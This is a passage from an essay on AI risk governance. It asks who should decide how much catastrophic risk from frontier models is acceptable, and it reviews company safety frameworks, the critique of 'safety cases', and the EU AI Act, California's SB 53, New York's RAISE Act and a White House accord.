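The case for drift is that the framework had not described the safeguards a Critical model would need, so OpenAI had to decide what protection was good enough when it had such a model ready to sell. Setting a threshold in advance is supposed to prevent that situation. The pauses are also ambiguous evidence, because they came so soon after the Hugging Face break-in. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI intended to rewrite the rules.

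OpenAI's conduct in September fits the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, but many other decisions would have fit it too. None of the twelve frameworks gave a firm numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that may get through. OpenAI therefore had no such standard to publish beside Astra's result, and outsiders had to take the company's word that the remaining risk was low enough.

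### Who is entitled to decide

Khlaaf and Myers West object to any company deciding how much AI risk is acceptable. Following Starr, they think this decision belongs to the public's representatives. They argue that, without a public limit, developers have set their own and justified it by the need to stay ahead of China.

They think the borrowed term "safety case" hides this change. In established safety engineering, a safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system meets a limit somebody has already set. For example, the equipment that shuts down a chemical plant might be allowed to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the safety case would show that it meets that limit. Google DeepMind's framework, by their account, uses a safety case to help set the limit. A company that both chooses the limit and argues that it has met it can hardly fail, yet the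 term suggests to officials that the product has passed the same kind of test as the chemical plant's equipment.

The obvious reply is that no public body has set a limit for developers to replace, as Khlaaf and Myers West acknowledge. Until one does, companies have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept each time they release a model.

That reply justifies companies in stating a limit for now, but not in keeping the decision for themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West note that the industry lobbies the governments that might take over that decision. A company could answer the charge by publishing its figure, inviting objections to it as HSE did in Britain, and supporting a law that would replace it.

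Khlaaf and Myers West somewhat idealise the history when they describe earlier American safety limits as the product of broad democratic deliberation. FDA officials chose one in a million for cancer risk after a round of public comments, and in Britain HSE chose its own numbers. The better contrast with AI developers is that those officials worked for the public, published their figures and had no product to sell. Khlaaf and Myers West also regard the danger of human extinction as speculative, but their argument about who should decide does not depend on that, and somebody who believes the developers' estimates has even more reason to want the limit under public control.

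### What the law requires

Legislators have so far required companies to manage AI risk without saying how much is acceptable. Levy and Perl found no figure for acceptable risk in the EU's AI Act, the risk management framework of the American standards agency NIST, or the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding international treaty on AI.

The AI Act comes closest to setting an accepted level of risk in its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assist the police. The developer must reduce the remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable". Levy and Perl cite legal scholars who object that developers largely certify their own compliance, so the company will usually judge what is acceptable. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

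Different rules cover general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk" can show compliance by signing a code of practice and giving its safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Under a December 2024 draft of the code, companies were to state the conditions in which they would stop because they could not keep risk below an unacceptable level, which left them to decide what level was unacceptable. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code calls for "state of the art" methods of estimating and modelling risk but does not define them. Experts disagree about what the state of the art is, so a company also has wide freedom in how it estimates risk.

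California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. This gives some legal force to promises that companies made voluntarily in Seoul. But a company that commits to keeping the yearly chance of a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 can be fined for missing that standard, so it takes on more legal risk than one that commits only to "appropriate" measures, which set almost no standard. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A $1 million fine is also tiny compared with the $2 trillion at which investors might value Anthropic. New York has also passed a law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

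On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The EU and Californian laws contain numbers, but neither of those below is a limit on risk:

| Law or agreement | Legal force | A number in it | What the number measures |
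|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages | 10²⁵ | Computing operations in training, above which a model may count as a systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | $1 million | Largest fine for each violation of a company's own framework |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None reported | – |

The EU's figure, a number of computing operations used in training, is the closest to a risk threshold, but it only selects models for closer attention. Developers can measure these operations precisely, but the total is a poor measure of danger because two models trained with the same amount of computing may differ greatly in what they can do and who can use them.

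According to press reports, companies agreed under the accord to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own procedures. Anthropic had already commissioned yearly reviews of this kind, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor would need a risk limit to report that a model is too dangerous to release, and the companies have not agreed on one.
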